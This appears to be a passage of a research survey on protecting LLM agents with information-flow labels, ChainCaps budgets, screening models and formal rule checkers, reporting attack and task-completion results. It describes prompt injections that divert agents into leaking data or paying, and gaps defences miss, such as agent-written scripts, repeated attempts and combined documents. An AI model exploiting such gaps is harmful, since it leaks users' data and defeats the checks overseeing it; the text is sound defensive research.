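Information-flow control follows data through a system and restricts where it can go. *SPA* (2026) explains the two kinds of label it uses. A confidentiality label gives the sensitivity of the data, and an integrity label gives its trustworthiness. Because anything in the context window may influence the model's next action, the context needs labels too. If item i has sensitivity c_i and trustworthiness t_i on ordered scales, the labels of the context are

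C = max c_i and I = min t_i.

A tool can then refuse a call if C exceeds the sensitivity the tool may receive or if I is lower than the trust it requires. The Lisbon agent can't post to a public review site after it reads the employee's passport, or use a payment tool that requires trusted input after it reads a hotel's website. The method addresses both leaks and injected instructions. However, the agent has to read hotel websites before it can pay for a room, so applying the rule strictly would stop the trip.

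Doshi and colleagues, writing in January, propose a more flexible system for agents with a narrow job. Developers first list who could lose something and how, then turn each danger into a rule about data or the order of calls. The calendar agent would have rules of four kinds:

- It must not send private event details to people who aren't attending.
- It must email every attendee after it changes an event.
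- It may send the first such email without asking.
- It must ask the user before it includes anything private.

A program outside the agent would enforce these rules, which would require every MCP tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far others can trust its output. As with MCP's existing hints, a client can rely on these labels only if it trusts whoever wrote them, so the researchers suggest certification or limiting agents to approved vendors. They tested the design in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy found leaks without the rules but none with them, and useful sequences such as rescheduling a meeting remained possible. The test involved no language model, so it did not measure how many tasks an agent would complete.

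Such labels spread, which is a long-standing problem. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it produces counts as sensitive, and so does everything other agents produce from that output. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. A strict system might block these calls for that reason.

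Labels spread least when agents could send data directly to where it was needed. They spread further when everything passed through a central orchestrator, the arrangement that Kim and colleagues found best at preserving shared facts. In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, the orchestrator raised the affected share by about five percentage points over direct communication. But 20 agents with direct links to one another have 190 connections to monitor, compared with 20 through an orchestrator. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement stopped it entirely, because some steps depend on sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower a label. Their simulation included no language model either, so it measures how labels spread but not how many tasks would fail.

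### Following one confidential value through ChainCaps

ChainCaps replaces the single sensitivity label with a list of places where a value may still go, which Jiang and colleagues call its budget. The system is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. A person first writes a manifest for each tool that specifies where data from it may go, which outside effects it can have and what limits apply to its results. If tool t uses the values x₁ to x_k to produce y, the budget of y is

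B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ ... ∩ B(x_k),

where Pass(t) is the tool's own limit. The result can go only where every input could have gone. Before a call with an outside effect, the proxy checks that the destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to it.

Suppose an agent has to compare a company's salaries with industry averages. The company allows salary data on the user's screen but nowhere else.

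| Step | Call | Budget or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch industry averages from the web | Screen, email |
| 2 | Read the salary spreadsheet | Screen |
| 3 | Summarise both | Screen |
| 4 | Show the summary to the user | Allowed |
| 5 | Email the summary to a mailing list | Blocked |

If the summary tool has no limit of its own, the calculation at step 3 is

{screen, email} ∩ {screen, email} ∩ {screen} = {screen}.

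Once the agent mixes the averages with salaries, it can no longer email them, and rewording or reformatting the summary can't restore that permission. Each step can only remove permitted destinations, so ChainCaps allows a call only if every source of its data permitted that destination from the start. An exception requires a signed token, which releases one particular message once.

The model could also skip the summary tool and type the salaries into an email. ChainCaps therefore gives the whole context window a budget, which shrinks with each value that enters. After step 2, the agent can't email anything without a token, even a note about the time of a meeting. If it had read the spreadsheet first, the proxy might have blocked the web search too, since a query can carry salary figures out of the company. On a set of difficult but harmless cases, clearing the context budget between tasks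 reduced unnecessary blocks from 45 to 20 percent.

Jiang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, three times each on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks. Depending on the model, 25 to 68 percent of the attacks succeeded without ChainCaps, and 0 to 4.8 percent succeeded with it. The models completed every ordinary task without ChainCaps and 96 to 100 percent with it. ChainCaps added a median delay of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used routes the proxy couldn't fully monitor, such as a script the agent wrote for later use.

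These results depend heavily on the manifests:

| Who prepared the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Authors without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor manifests were worse in both respects, since they blocked half of the ordinary work and let most attacks through. The checklist closed most of the gap, which suggests that a company can avoid many of these failures with modest effort.

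When the manifests are correct, ChainCaps restores a version of the eighth assumption for restricted data. But two documents that are each allowed to leave the company can reveal a secret when read together, and the intersection of their budgets would still allow an email. The budgets also don't add up amounts of money, so the $1,500 limit still needs a separate check.

### Fixed rules, screening models and completed tasks

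The main alternative to fixed rules is to have a language model screen an agent's inputs or calls for anything suspicious. This needs no labels and can recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. But a screen that judges each piece of text separately can miss what matters about an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a content classifier may judge a command to delete all files by the surrounding text rather than by the permanence of the deletion. Such screens also tend to overlook harm that builds up over several steps.

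Attackers can also try repeatedly, as Doshi and colleagues note. If a screen misses 1 percent of attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

An attacker who learns from failures would probably do better than that. A fixed rule blocks a forbidden call every time, so repeating the call doesn't help the attacker.

A language model with good information can apply a policy as well as a program can. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) collected facts about tools by running them and reading their source code, because they didn't trust the tools' descriptions. They then gave the same facts to a set of logic rules, a scoring program and a language model. All three judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, including chains in which an agent read sensitive data and then used the network. Results became much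 worse when they removed the rules about combinations. Twenty scenarios are too few to separate three good methods, but the results suggest that the facts matter at least as much as the method used to judge them.

Rule-based defences and models trained to detect injections can both stop useful work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which injected text is meant to divert an agent from shopping and other everyday tasks. Six defences stopped most attacks but let the agent complete few tasks. The other three let it complete many tasks but stopped few attacks. The six included defences of both types, so neither type had a clear advantage.

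Summers and colleagues' own system records where each argument of a call came from. If a user wants to reorder a shirt, the product number must come from the order history and not from an advertisement in an email. With Qwen3 235B, agents completed 61 percent of tasks and no attack succeeded. This result depends partly on language models, because a model wrote the rules for each task and some rules call a model to judge whether a text contains instructions aimed at the agent. On another benchmark, overly strict rules made one model complete fewer tasks.

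The cost of a rule depends on how much it forbids and what the agent learns when it breaks one:

| System and test | Response to a forbidden call | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and colleagues, AgentDyn | End the task | −36.2 points |
| | General warning | −10.5 points |
| | The broken rule and safe sources of data | +6.5 points |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | Refusal without a reason | −3.8 points |
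| | The broken rule and a hint | −1.8 points, not significant |
| LeanGuard, DTap with read-only access | The broken rule and a hint | −40.6 points |

A specific explanation can increase the number of completed tasks, because it returns a diverted agent to its original task. *APPA* (2026) also favours recovery over stopping, because an agent whose labels can only get stricter eventually has no permitted actions left.

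LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs guarantee that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, 45 rules covered 43 tools, and the agents executed none of the calls that the rules forbade. Without the rules, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls.

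When agents on DTap were allowed to read but not change anything, the success rate of attacks through content fell from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mostly because those tasks required changes. In the telecom tasks, which seldom required changes, completion stayed at about 75 percent.

Fixed rules also miss harm that involves no forbidden call, so LeanGuard can't stop an agent from giving a customer false information. When the harm was in the agent's reply, attacks on the customer-service and travel agents still succeeded in 30.2 percent of cases, compared with 41.0 percent without the rules. A screening model is useful against these attacks because detecting them requires interpreting the reply. But if the model can block calls, it may also stop most permitted work, as the second model in Xiao and colleagues' tests did.

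Asking a person to approve only the few calls that a rule can identify but not settle works better than asking about every doubtful call, because people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

For the Lisbon trip, the company could let passport details reach only the airline and the hotel. Hotel websites could influence which room the agent proposes, but the employee's approval would fix the payee and the amount. The agent would use the employee's own accounts, so a hostile web page couldn't make it open a colleague's files. A screening model could read the email to the organisers before it goes out and ask the employee about any detail that looks private, because a label can't determine whether the organisers need to know why someone is arriving late.
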